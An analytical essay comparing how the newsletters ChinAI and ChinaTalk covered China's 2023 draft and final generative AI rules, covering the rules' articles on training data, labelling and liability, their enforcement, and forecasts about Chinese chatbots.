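# ChinAI and ChinaTalk on China's generative AI rules, April to August 2023

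## The two newsletters and the rules they covered

On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio, video or code. A revised version appeared on 13 July and took effect on 15 August. The rules applied to companies that wanted to offer the Chinese public something like ChatGPT, the chatbot the American firm OpenAI had released the previous November. They prompted an argument abroad about whether China would cripple its own AI industry. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the newsletter ChinAI, took part, as did Jordan Schneider and his colleagues at the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk.

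ChatGPT explains much of the draft's timing. *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum of specialists convened by Stanford University's DigiChina project, linked the draft to the sensation around ChatGPT and to a scramble among Chinese companies to offer similar products. The search company Baidu had launched its own chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March, to wide criticism. Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the Beijing consultancy Trivium, mentioned a rumour about Alibaba in *China's draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*, an episode of The China Project's Sinica podcast. Before the draft came out, regulators had supposedly told the company not to release a major ChatGPT clone without talking to them.

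### ChinAI and ChinaTalk

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has sent out the *ChinAI Newsletter* roughly weekly since 2018, and had reached issue 361 by mid-2026. The newsletter's premise is that the people who know most about Chinese AI are often Chinese people who already write about it in Chinese. Ding accepts that journalists and China specialists are useful, but he prefers to translate Chinese sources. He draws on government documents, think-tank papers, the press and "self-media", the Chinese term for accounts that individuals and small outfits run on social platforms.

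ChinAI's *GPT Medicine Beyond Imagination*, published on 28 August 2023, follows the newsletter's usual format. It features an article from Huxiu, a Chinese technology platform, on how doctors had reacted to large language models (the systems behind chatbots). Ding explains who wrote the article and why it matters, then lists what he takes from it. Every reader gets the same content, and those who can afford to pay do so voluntarily, a model Ding compares to those of *The Guardian* and Wikipedia.

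ChinaTalk is larger and more mixed than ChinAI. In *What is ChinaTalk?*, Schneider says it covers China, technology and US-China relations, and describes himself as its publisher and podcast host. He ran it on nights and weekends for six years before going full time in 2023. ChinaTalk's *2023 in review* (2023) reports 145 newsletter editions and more than eighty podcast episodes that year, with free subscribers growing from 20,000 to 30,000. Nicholas Welch did most of the editing. Irene Zhang wrote about technology and culture, including a later test of how Ernie Bot handled sensitive questions. Some content is paywalled, but at the end of 2023 subscriptions still did not pay for one full-time employee, and the newsletter relied on advertisers and two philanthropic funders.

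ChinaTalk translates Chinese sources too, but usually only in excerpts. Zhang's *China's ChatGPT Fever* (2023), a February post for paying subscribers, uses passages from Chinese media to address several questions, including how Beijing's city government planned to support domestic language models. Much of the source material comes from WeChat, the messaging and publishing app, according to ChinaTalk's *The WeChat AI Field Guide*. The newsletter also publishes interviews, policy essays and a good deal of first-person opinion.

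When Ding translates an article, he is recommending it as informative, and he may well disagree with it. He also comments in his own voice, as on 14 August 2023, when he used an issue to question new American limits on investment in Chinese AI firms. But his forecast for the April draft appeared in the magazine *Asterisk*, which interviewed him for *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023). ChinaTalk's judgement of the draft is easier to find, because Zhang published it in the newsletter on 14 April, three days after the CAC released the text. Judging by the titles in ChinaTalk's *Sitemap*, hers was its only post that year devoted to the draft.

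Ding appeared on Schneider's podcast in 2023 to discuss his research on diffusion, meaning how widely an economy adopts a technology after its invention. Schneider wrote that this research drove much of his own work for the rest of the year. When the two agree about Chinese AI after that conversation, their agreement should therefore count for somewhat less than two independent opinions would.

### From draft to law

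The CAC supervises content on Chinese websites and apps and plays a large part in enforcing the country's data laws. It gave the public until 10 May to comment on the April text, the Draft Measures. Six other agencies then joined it in issuing the final version, the Interim Measures: the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology, and of public security, and the National Radio and Television Administration.

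The heads of the seven agencies signed the final text on 10 July, as the English version of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) shows, and the CAC released it to the public on 13 July. The Library of Congress's *China* (2023) gives the signing date, while Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) gives the release date.

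Most of the legal duties fall on the "provider". Under Article 5 of the draft, that meant any organisation or individual using generative AI to offer services such as chat or image generation. It included firms that let others generate content through a programming interface, which lets one company's software use another company's model. A provider was responsible, as the producer, for whatever the system generated. Inside Privacy (2023), the blog of the law firm Covington, pointed out that Article 5 did not distinguish between a company supplying a model in the background and a company building an app on top of it. Covington's lawyers could not tell whether "the public" included business customers, or whether the rules would reach a foreign service that was not aimed at China.

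It was also unclear whether the draft covered research. In Huang, Toner and colleagues' translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the draft applies to the research, development and use of generative AI products "and to the provision of services to the public". Read literally, that includes a laboratory that never offers its model to the public. Covington's lawyers thought the phrase about the public also limited research, development and use. The Chinese text supports their reading, because it describes those who develop or use such products *to serve* the public in mainland China. An English reader in April could easily have thought the draft was broader than it was.

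### The rules that came before

The Draft Measures were the third set of Chinese rules on algorithms in little more than a year. The first, in force from 2022, dealt with recommendation algorithms. Schaefer told The China Project that the regulators defined these by function, as systems that take in a constant stream of user data and make a recommendation from it. The rules therefore covered software that schedules delivery drivers, as well as the shopping suggestions and social media feeds that most people associate with the term. If one driver ran red lights and finished a trip in 15 minutes, the algorithm would set that time as the target for the next driver. Ding told *Asterisk* that an investigative report on these drivers was one of the most important turning points in Chinese attitudes to algorithms, though foreigners almost never discuss it.

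The second set covered "deep synthesis", the regulators' term for media that AI has generated or altered. The rules were adopted on 25 November 2022 and took effect on 10 January 2023, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's New AI Regulations*. They were a response to concern about deepfakes, including fabricated videos of political leaders, false news and revenge pornography. The drafters again wrote a broad definition, which included text and chatbots, and they required labels on synthetic content. *Decoding China's Ambitious Generative AI Regulations* (Huang and Curl, 2023) also lists identity registration for users and a database of undesirable inputs among the provisions.

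The deep synthesis rules already covered ChatGPT-style services and were three months old when the CAC published new ones. Daum, a senior research scholar at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center, saw little difference between the two definitions and was surprised that an update had come so quickly. Schaefer thought it came because the deep synthesis rules didn't address training data, the material a model learns from, and ChatGPT had made that omission look serious.

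Schaefer and Daum both took the speed as a sign of how China regulates. Officials in a one-party system can issue an unfinished rule and revise it later without a long legislative fight, so Schaefer said Chinese regulators "like to fail fast and often". On that view, a draft is an opening position, and forecasting an industry's future from the draft's strictest clauses is risky. Daum made an exception for speech. He said rules for new industries are often aspirational, but the state regulated speech long before the internet, and the consequences there are very real.

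### Assessment, filing and licence

Article 6 of the draft placed two procedures between a finished product and its public launch. Both came from older rules.

The CAC devised the security assessment in 2018 for online services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity", meaning services through which people might sway opinion or organise, such as forums and live streaming. Operators of these services must keep politically sensitive material off their platforms. Chambers' *Navigating the Legal Requirements of Generative Artificial Intelligence in China* suggests that the category could cover all consumer-facing information services. A company can carry out the assessment itself or hire a third party. According to Inside Privacy, the assessment covers whether the service verifies its users' real identities, how it protects personal information, and what internal system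 it has for reviewing content, among other things. The April draft required an assessment for every public generative AI service, but the July text, as Pekingnology noted in comparing the two, required one only for services in the 2018 category.

The 2022 recommendation rules introduced algorithm filing. A company gives the CAC its name, the form of its service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report on the algorithm. The deep synthesis rules extended this requirement to generated media, and the CAC published its first list of filed deep synthesis algorithms in June 2023, between the draft and the final measures.

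In law, a company that files (*bei'an* in Chinese) gives the authority prescribed information to put on record. If it needs a licence, it must apply for permission and may not act until the authority has examined the application and consented, which it may refuse to do. Article 6 used the language of filing and did not provide for the CAC to grant or refuse approval. Ye (2023) accurately reported for Reuters on the day of the draft, in *China proposes measures to manage generative AI services*, that the regulator wanted firms to *submit* assessments before launching.

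Not all English accounts kept that wording. Covington's lawyers wrote that a provider must "apply to the CAC for a security assessment", which sounds much more like asking permission. The Chinese verb, *shenbao*, can mean either to report something to an authority or to apply for it, so the text was somewhat ambiguous. Both steps had to come before launch, so officials could presumably delay a product without formally refusing it, by handling the paperwork slowly or repeatedly asking for more. The CAC later developed a separate practice, model registration, in which it reviews a generative AI service and lists it before public release. That is far closer to a licence in effect, but "filing" in the April draft does not refer to it.

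ChinaTalk's *AI in Chains*, published after the final rules took effect, cites an estimate that smaller firms and startups made up 44.2% of the Chinese companies that had filed algorithms. Preparing the documents for even a simple filing could take people at these companies away from fixing bugs and releasing new versions.

### Who translated the draft

Two legal translation projects translated the full Draft Measures into English. Daum translated them for China Law Translate, the website he runs. Seaton Huang, Helen Toner, Zac Haluza and Rogier Creemers translated them for DigiChina, and Graham Webster edited that version, consulting the China Law Translate one. Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

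ChinaTalk relied on this work. In *China's New AI Regulations* (2023), Zhang told her readers that she had used China Law Translate's full text and pointed them to DigiChina's as an alternative. The choice slightly affected the wording they read, but not what a chatbot company would have had to do. In the clause she quoted first, generated content must "embody the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of values, and must not incite "subversion of national sovereignty". Huang and colleagues translate the first verb as "reflect" and the second phrase as "subversion of state power". Their version of the second phrase is closer to the Chinese, which refers to the state's hold on power, not to foreign encroachment.

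ChinaTalk translated Chinese reactions to the draft for that article. Zhang closed with the responses of four leading Chinese lawyers and reported that many in the country's legal community doubted that anyone could enforce the rules as written.

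## ChinaTalk's view: content controls would slow Chinese chatbots and be hard to enforce

On 3 March 2023, more than five weeks before the CAC published its draft rules, ChinaTalk's Nicholas Welch and Jordan Schneider argued in Foreign Policy's *China's Censors Are Afraid of What Chatbots Might Say* (2023) that China's ambition to lead the world in AI would soon conflict with its own censorship. They wrote that the Communist Party cared more about controlling information than about innovation, which "may dramatically hinder" the development and release of large language models and could leave China slightly behind the West. Schneider had been blunter in a Twitter thread on 24 February, where he named the Party itself as the obstacle. He reprinted the thread's opening in *ChatXiPT, Tweets of the Week, Three Body Problem, Trudeau Troubles* (2023), a ChinaTalk edition published the same day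 as the essay.

Zhang applied the forecast to the draft. Her post of 14 April credits Schneider and Welch with the argument that the danger of crossing red lines would limit what Chinese firms could invent. It then repeats three sentences of their essay verbatim, except for dropping the opening "Yet". The essay and the post are therefore one opinion, which ChinaTalk did not reach by studying the draft's clauses. Zhang added an account of how the rules might work.

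The worry already had some basis. ChatYuan, an early Chinese chatbot, went offline over rule violations six days after its launch in February, according to Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?* (2023). One user had adapted a protest slogan against the zero-Covid policy to ask the chatbot what people should say yes to if they said no to PCR tests. It answered "Yes to virus". On the social platform Weibo, another user predicted that any Chinese ChatGPT would be censored and full of advertisements, with machines and people vetting both questions and answers.

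The essay's prediction is hard to score. "May" allows for no effect at all, "dramatically" and "a pace behind" suggest effects of quite different sizes, and the passage Zhang repeated gives no date. The mechanism is easier to check, by comparing it with the draft's articles.

### Zhang's reading of the draft

Article 4 required generated content to reflect the Core Socialist Values and banned a long list of material, from separatism to false information. Zhang called this a tall order, but hardly a departure from the rest of Chinese internet censorship. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University made the same point in the DigiChina forum. He noted that the CAC had issued very similar rules for all kinds of online content since gaining primary authority over it in 2014, with the same sort of banned list and the same liability for large service providers.

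The demands about truth were newer. Article 4 required output to be true and accurate, and Article 7 required providers to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. Zhang took Article 7 to mean that providers must fact-check all of that data. Article 7 did not prescribe a check of every item, but it is hard to see how else a company could have guaranteed this. Baidu's Ernie already made things up, and she concluded that publicly available technology could not fully comply. She also cited a suggestion from Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, that "diversity" might be deliberately vague to give the CAC more power to inspect training data.

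Other specialists thought Article 7 was the most damaging part of the draft. Kendra Schaefer told The China Project that it would rule out training a model on the whole internet, which is full of inaccurate and unobjective material, and that Chinese companies could not legally compete with foreign ones under that restriction. Jeremy Daum pointed out that a famous painting of a unicorn is false, since unicorns don't exist, but a copy of it in a training set may be a perfectly accurate reproduction. He also found the copyright clause circular, because it banned data that infringed copyright when the open legal question was whether using a work for training infringes copyright at all.

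Helen Toner wrote for DigiChina that the rule might push Chinese teams to build better data filters than their foreign rivals had, but she thought they were more likely to struggle to assemble datasets large enough to keep pace. Her argument supports ChinaTalk's forecast of delay on different grounds, because a developer short of usable data falls behind even if its chatbot never says anything political.

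Article 17, on disclosure, required providers to describe the source, scale, type and quality of their training data, their rules for human annotation (the labels and corrections people add to data), the amount and type of annotated data, and their basic algorithms. Zhang compared these requirements with what Baidu had already published about Ernie. A 2021 paper on an earlier version, ERNIE 3.0, listed its training data by source: encyclopaedias, Baidu's search and question-and-answer products, web text, poetry and couplets, medical, legal and financial data, and a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) with more than 50 million facts. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, spoke at the launch of Ernie Bot in March 2023 of trillions of web pages, tens of billions of pieces of search and image data, hundreds of billions of pieces of daily voice data, and a knowledge graph of 55 trillion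 facts.

Measured against Article 17, those two statements cover sources and types reasonably well but scale only loosely. They include no measure of quality and no information about annotation. The two figures for the knowledge graph differ by a factor of about a million, and an outsider cannot tell whether they describe different things or one of them is wrong. Zhang thought regulators would find such disclosures unsatisfactory because they did not address political security, bias or factual accuracy. She also remarked that China was setting this standard just as American firms were reconsidering whether to reveal their training data.

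Her quotation from Article 17 leaves out its opening words, though. In the translation by Huang and colleagues, providers must supply the information "in accordance with the requirements of" the CAC and other departments, so the regulators could have asked for a great deal or for very little. The article also did not specify who would receive the information. Caroline Meinhardt, in the DigiChina forum, assumed that it would go to users, but a confidential report to the CAC would also have fitted the wording.

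Article 16 of the generative AI rules told providers to mark "images, videos, and other content" in line with the deep synthesis rules. Zhang noted that Baidu's image generator already watermarked its pictures, but she was wrong to add that no similar rules covered AI-generated text. In AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), Article 17 requires a conspicuous label on the output of "smart dialogue" and "smart writing" services where it might confuse or mislead the public. Article 16 of the same provisions requires a technical mark on everything a service generates, and Article 18 forbids anyone to remove either kind.

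She had better grounds for doubting that labels would work. Schaefer told The China Project that a label in a chatbot's window disappears when somebody copies the answer and pastes it elsewhere. Daum wondered whether a person who reposted such text would be liable for removing a tag they had never seen. He also distinguished the visible label, which warns the reader, from the technical mark, which lets officials trace the content to the tool that made it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was still working on labelling in March 2025, when it and three other agencies issued a separate set of rules, *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which cite the deep synthesis rules as part of their legal basis.

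The remaining articles concerned what would happen when something went wrong. Article 18 gave users the right to report unlawful output to the authorities. Zhang observed that Chinese users already do much of the political moderation on social platforms. Some might keep quiet to protect a favourite chatbot, but competitors and journalists would happily expose its failures. Under Article 19, a provider could do no more to a misbehaving user than cut off the service, but Article 9 required users to give their real identities, so investigators could still find the person.

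After a report, Article 15 gave the provider three months to retrain the model so that it would not produce the same content again. Zhang called this a grace period and thought it might spare the CAC from shutting down too many products. But the three months applied to retraining, which was required in addition to "content filtering and other such measures". Article 13 separately obliged providers to stop generating content that broke the rules once they knew about it. A company therefore had to block the offending answer while it retrained the model.

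Article 20 set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $14,600) for providers that refused to make corrections or whose cases were serious. Zhang rightly said these sums were not harsh. The fines were also a fallback, since officials were to apply the existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information first, which carry their own penalties. For a company like Baidu, the serious threats in Article 20 were the suspension or termination of its service and, as Zhang noted, a criminal investigation.

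### From vague rules to cautious companies

Together, the essay and the post argue that companies will hold back because they are liable for whatever their models produce, developers cannot guarantee what that will be, and the limits on speech are vague.

Few people disputed that a chatbot's output is hard to guarantee. Kimball Chen explained in the DigiChina forum that models learn patterns from text and have no inherent grasp of truth. Paul Triolo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, added that China's censors had long relied on lists of forbidden keywords, which would fail with a system that composes a new answer to every question. Huan Li, who created WeChaty, an open-source program for building chatbots, told Vice that a company could in theory train its model on approved content or place a censoring layer between the model and the user.

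Kaiser Kuo, who hosts the Sinica podcast, raised an objection on The China Project. OpenAI had made ChatGPT much less likely to produce racist or sexist text through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Chinese companies could presumably do the same with stricter standards. Schaefer replied that it depended on whether regulators would let companies make mistakes in public while they worked the problems out. That seems right, and it makes the question one of official tolerance rather than engineering. Article 15 at least shows that the drafters expected models to fail sometimes.

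A cruder solution is to make the chatbot refuse to answer. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, a later study that put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models, found that the Chinese ones refused far more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions. ChinaTalk's 2024 test, *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, compared models offered in China with uncensored versions available abroad and found a "functional balance" between content control and quality. Neither study measured how much time or money compliance took, but both suggest that it made answers worse mainly when users asked about politics.

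Matthew Mittelsteadt, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, had given a reason to expect something like this in a guest piece that Schneider published the same day as the March essay. He argued that people use chatbots to edit their writing, find recipes and plan trips, and will drop one that recommends Mao's *Little Red Book* when they ask which cheese goes with a wine. A company can therefore put in only so much propaganda before it loses users. But Mittelsteadt also thought that if the state made engineers spread Party thought, they would have less time to make a good product, which is close to what Schneider and Welch feared.

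The limits are also vague. Vice called China's censorship guidelines "ambiguous and mercurial", and when Schaefer asked Daum whether Chinese law defined authenticity, accuracy or objectivity, Daum said of course not. But Baidu and its rivals had spent years guessing what the authorities would tolerate in search results and social media posts, and The Wire China observed that they were experienced in managing huge workforces of censors. Baidu therefore knew where to begin with Article 4, while an American start-up might not have.

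Article 5 made the provider liable for output. Toner told DigiChina that this rule was appealingly simple, and that European policymakers had been puzzling over the same problem for months. But a company that sold access to its model would be liable for everything its customers' apps produced, including problems caused by the customers' own design choices. That would give it good reason to be choosy about customers. Sun and Zeng reported in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that legal commentators worried about small firms in particular and feared that the strict duties on data would slow development.

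The least certain step is whether all this makes companies hold back, though some evidence suggested that it did. The Wire China wrote that after Beijing's 2021 crackdown on technology firms, all of them knew the danger of getting ahead of the regulators, and that Baidu was likely to be very careful with Ernie. Baidu's preview of the chatbot in March was a recording with simple questions, such as a request to summarise the plot of a science-fiction novel. Weerasekara and Ricci (2023), in *Chip war and censorship hobble Chinese tech giants in chatbot race*, said the company did this to avoid politically and factually incorrect answers. Because a recording guards against both kinds of answer, it is weak evidence of the effect of censorship alone.

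Several specialists expected companies to change direction rather than slow down. Creemers predicted in the DigiChina forum that Chinese services would become more task-specific, since people don't usually ask a car or a toaster for political opinions. Baidu had already announced partnerships with makers of cars and household goods. Schaefer expected something similar in the short and medium term. A car manufacturer, for example, could train a model on its own customer data and show regulators a single, narrow use. Kuo thought this absurd because nobody needs an enormous neural network for a small set of fixed tasks. Daum doubted that the public would settle for such narrow services, and expected AI-generated content to keep spreading on Chinese social media because people wanted it.

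ChinaTalk had also published a rival explanation for any Chinese lag. In February Zhang translated a widely read article by Xiao Fang, a reporter at the business outlet Jiemian, who blamed poor training material and the technology industry's habits. Xiao cited figures showing that Chinese content made up 1.4% of the world's top ten million websites, against 60.4% for English. Xiao also wrote that platforms blocked one another from their content, and that the big companies fought over the same markets in short video, takeaway food and consumer loans instead of doing research. In an added note, Schneider doubted that the quality of discussion in a language would decide how good its models were. But if Xiao was even partly right, Chinese chatbots could have fallen behind without new rules, so a lag alone would not have proved Schneider and Welch correct.

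### Weak enforcement and strong deterrence

Zhang described Chinese censorship as very effective overall but reactive, manual and sometimes haphazard up close. During the "white paper" protests of November 2022, censors struggled to keep up with the footage people shared. She did not think the system was ready for software that produces endless text and images and might become better than humans at evading censorship. Only paying subscribers can read the four lawyers' reactions, but the post's subtitle suggests treating the rules as "a beautiful vision for humanity".

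ChinaTalk's doubt about enforcement is in tension with its forecast that content controls would slow Chinese chatbots. If the CAC could not enforce the rules, companies had less reason to fear them. Zhang did not address this problem directly.

Daum's account of Chinese speech regulation on The China Project suggests how rules that are hard to enforce could still slow chatbots. He said officials act when speech causes a disturbance, rather than trying to punish every forbidden statement, and the knowledge that they might act makes other people cautious. Triolo likewise told DigiChina that the rules would probably serve at first as a deterrent, and Meinhardt called them a powerful lever for shutting down products that violated privacy. A regulator can miss most violations and still frighten a company that has a single flagship chatbot to lose. The same reasoning implies that officials could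 calm the industry by being lenient for a while, without changing the text of the rules.

In May, officials acted against a disturbance in this way. In *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime*, Schneider and Zhang (2023) relayed news reports that police in the northwestern province of Gansu had arrested a man surnamed Hong, apparently the first person in China detained over his use of ChatGPT. He had allegedly asked ChatGPT for slightly different versions of a false story about a train crash, to get past spam filters, and posted them from 21 Baidu accounts at once. The posts drew more than 15,000 clicks.

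The police announcement mentioned artificial intelligence, but the charge was "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a catch-all offence that Chinese authorities often use against people they consider a nuisance. The Draft Measures were not yet in force. The deep synthesis rules were in force and forbade users to create fake news, but they contained no penalty of their own for someone like Hong. Zhang speculated that the choice of charge had to do with Hong's bypassing China's internet controls to reach ChatGPT. A simpler explanation is that the offence already covered online rumours. Daum had mentioned in late April that the authorities extended it to them in 2013 by treating the internet as a public place where a person can cause a disturbance. The case involved a user and a foreign chatbot, so it is weak evidence of how the CAC would treat Baidu.

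The security assessment before launch was probably the most practical way to enforce the rules against companies, but the free part of Zhang's April post does not mention it. She discusses only ways of catching violations once a chatbot is in use, through a user's complaint, a journalist's discovery or an inspection. With an assessment before launch, the CAC would not need to read millions of conversations, and a delay could cost a company more than a fine of 100,000 yuan. Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan, lawyers at Covington, listed the assessment first among the practical challenges they described to DigiChina. Seaton Huang noted that QiAnXin, a Chinese cybersecurity company, was already exploring services to help developers meet the requirements.

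Later reports on enforcement are mixed. A ChinaTalk contributor described the rules as onerous on paper but so far loosely enforced in *Inside China's AI Ecosystem*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. By the end of 2025, the authorities were removing nearly a million AI-generated items in three months, according to Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025). It is unclear whether this supports Zhang's doubts, because we don't know how much material the authorities missed.

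In April 2023 the draft rules could still change. Schaefer expected companies to tell the CAC that Article 7 would kill them, and thought that comparing the draft with the final version would show what they had complained about. Several of the articles Zhang examined had changed by July.

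## Jeffrey Ding's view: what held Chinese models back, and what ChinAI translated

In an interview published in June 2023, *Asterisk* asked Jeffrey Ding about fears that the draft rules' limits on training data would cripple Chinese laboratories. Ding replied that Chinese regulators often soften their drafts, as they had a few years earlier with the cybersecurity law's requirements on storing data inside China. The clauses on personal information, accuracy and intellectual property would impose real constraints if officials enforced them to the letter, but he thought officials were more likely to relax them.

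Ding assumed the state would require chatbots to exclude politically sensitive material, as it did with WeChat and Baidu's search results. A company can train a model to avoid forbidden subjects, but it can't be certain the training will always work, so it would also have to censor answers after the model had produced them. Ding called this "a huge burden" that OpenAI did not have. He thought companies might focus on products for businesses instead, because those have less power to sway the public.

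Ding's forecast is easier to check than ChinaTalk's because he named which part of the draft he expected to soften and which he expected to stay.

### Why Chinese models were already behind

Ding attributed the gap with American models mostly to other causes. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) surveyed 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022. Drawing on that work, Ding told *Asterisk* that Chinese laboratories had needed about one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The deep synthesis rules and the April draft cannot have caused that delay, because the survey period ended before they could have had any effect, though older forms of censorship might have contributed.

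Ding's first explanation was commercial pressure. The best Chinese laboratories, such as Alibaba's DAMO Academy and Tencent, had to meet financial targets, while OpenAI and Google's DeepMind had more freedom to spend on research that might lead nowhere. A Chinese laboratory could justify building something like GPT-3 only after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked.

Ding also thought the Chinese teams lacked a technique like InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of training on human feedback, and had seen nothing like it among the 26 Chinese models. He did not think more computing power explained everything, and he attributed much of the difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT to this method. The principle looked simple, but he suspected that making it work took engineering know-how that nobody could learn from the published paper.

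If he was right, the technical lag and the content rules made each other worse. His interviewer pointed out that a company without good human-feedback training would struggle to keep its chatbot off the subject of Tiananmen Square. But Ding admitted that he might have missed some work, and evidence against his explanation soon appeared in ChinAI. In October, *The Long Road to Speech AI (part 2)* recommended a report by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, and quoted Concordia's finding that Chinese laboratories working on alignment mostly used variants of this training.

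### Diffusion and the longer race

Ding mainly researched how technologies spread through an economy, a slower process than the release of chatbots. He explained this work to Schneider and Teddy Collins, a former White House and DeepMind employee, in ChinaTalk's *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*. The "GPTs" in the title are general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which can change many industries but only after each industry has reorganised around them. Ding argued that spreading such technologies widely does more for a country's lasting economic power than inventing them first. Japan, for example, won large shares of the consumer electronics and semiconductor component markets in the 1980s. But its productivity stalled at about 90% of America's, partly because it trained too few software engineers to computerise the rest of its economy.

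He saw a similar weakness in China. Ding divided the indicators in global science and technology indexes into those that measure a country's capacity to innovate, such as research spending by its top three firms, and those that measure its capacity to spread existing inventions, such as cloud computing adoption. China's average ranking was almost thirty places lower on the second group than on the first. On AI in particular, he told *Asterisk* that about 400 American universities had at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, compared with about 100 in China. He used this as a rough guide to how many ordinary engineers a country could train to adapt an existing model to a particular job.

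On this view, rules that delayed a chatbot by a few months would hardly matter. Ding said that technologies had historically taken decades to spread, measured from when 1% of an early-adopting sector uses a technology to when the typical industry reaches 50%. Collins objected that software spreads far more easily than steam engines did. Ding granted that his estimates might be somewhat out of date, but cited research finding that diffusion times had fallen only slightly.

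Regulation could still affect diffusion. Ding agreed with the *Asterisk* interviewer that keeping models away from consumers would slow their spread. He thought China was good at spreading consumer products such as digital payments, which demand little skill from their users, but bad at spreading industrial software and cloud computing, which need many trained engineers. His argument implies that censorship would also slow diffusion if it pushed companies from chatbots towards business tools. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding later listed regulatory obstacles and China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies among his evidence that the country was slow to adopt AI.

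On ChinaTalk, Schneider worried that if change came too fast, angry industries and voters would use legislation to block it, leaving everyone poorer. Ding answered that accidents could do the same damage, as they had to nuclear power, so "smart pragmatic regulation" might help a technology spread further. They were discussing AI policy in general, and the free part of the transcript does not mention the CAC's draft.

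Ding told *Asterisk* that open-source techniques, which speed up diffusion, weren't available to Chinese companies. That remark looks wrong in hindsight. By March 2025, Kaiser Kuo was asking him, in the Sinica Podcast episode *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, whether China's enthusiasm for open source might at last be closing the gap.

### China's rules as an argument for American ones

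US executives were citing China as a reason to be wary of regulation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that one danger of regulating AI was that China or somebody else would make faster progress. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had claimed in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". Ding answered this argument in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in *Foreign Affairs* on 2 June. He wrote it with Jenny Xiao, his co-author on the survey, and Helen Toner, who had helped translate the April draft. Its judgements are therefore not Ding's alone, though a summary of the same title by CSET, Toner's research centre, mentions only her.

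They argued that China was too far behind to overtake the United States soon. Chinese researchers had told them that China's language models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones, a longer lag than Ding had calculated from test results. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's WuDao 2.0 had impressed foreign journalists in 2021 because it had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. (Parameters are the numbers inside a model that determine how it processes information.) But the count was inflated because WuDao combined the predictions of several models. Of the Chinese models the researchers had examined, 17 used chips from the American company NVIDIA and only three used Chinese chips.

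Chinese laboratories also relied heavily on reproducing and adjusting foreign research. Toner, Xiao and Ding compared them to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did. Much of their argument depends on this comparison. If it holds, American rules that slowed American research would slow Chinese research too, largely removing the danger Altman described, unless Chinese teams learned to lead.

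The article's other main point was that Chinese developers already worked under much stricter rules than American ones. Toner, Xiao and Ding pointed to the deep synthesis rules, which obliged companies to "dispel rumors" that users spread with their products, and to the April draft's demand for accurate training data. Chinese developers also faced limits on speech. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Existing methods of restricting a model were crude, so companies had to choose between useful and safe answers, and the penalties in China pushed them towards safety.

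If China's rules were "a real impediment" to its companies, as the article suggested, then regulation can slow AI down, which is what Altman feared. Toner, Xiao and Ding answered that carefully designed rules need not obstruct innovation and that China's were heavy-handed. That distinction is reasonable, but the Chinese example shows only that Schmidt was wrong about China and that the United States had room to regulate more lightly than Beijing without giving China an advantage, not that American rules would not slow American companies.

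The argument also relied on draft rules that might change. Ding told *Asterisk* in the same month that officials would probably weaken the clauses on training data, yet the *Foreign Affairs* article describes the requirement to verify that data without warning readers that Chinese officials often soften draft rules. Without that requirement, the contrast with American law would have been smaller, though the points about speech, chips and borrowed research would have stood.

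### Where Ding and ChinaTalk differed

Like ChinaTalk, Ding expected liability for content to hold back Chinese chatbots, whatever happened to the rest of the draft rules.

Schneider and Ding disagreed more about how much this explained. Schneider had named the Communist Party itself as the obstacle. Ding gave more weight to commercial targets, missing techniques and, over the longer term, a shortage of ordinary engineers, none of which the CAC could fix by rewriting a rule. On this he was closer to Xiao Fang, the Jiemian reporter whose article Zhang had translated in February.

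ChinaTalk paid much closer attention to enforcement than Ding did. Zhang had gone through the draft article by article and asked how officials would catch violations. Ding told *Asterisk* only that strict enforcement would constrain companies, and did not discuss whether the CAC could manage it. He was more specific about how companies would react, expecting them to switch to different customers, while Schneider and Welch expected slower development.

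### What ChinAI published

ChinAI's four feature translations in August 2023, the month the rules took effect, were mostly about the people building and using the models, and none was of the Interim Measures. Ding began with a two-part history of the model builders of Wudaokou, a university neighbourhood in Beijing, then translated a report on a portrait app and the article on medical AI.

In October, Ding explained why he prefers long histories. When journalists ask him what China thinks about some aspect of AI, he tells them that Chinese people have diverse opinions and that reporters should learn the stories of at least three people. He gives policymakers similar advice before they make drastic changes. Legal texts also had their own translators, such as DigiChina and China Law Translate, so another version by Ding would have added little.

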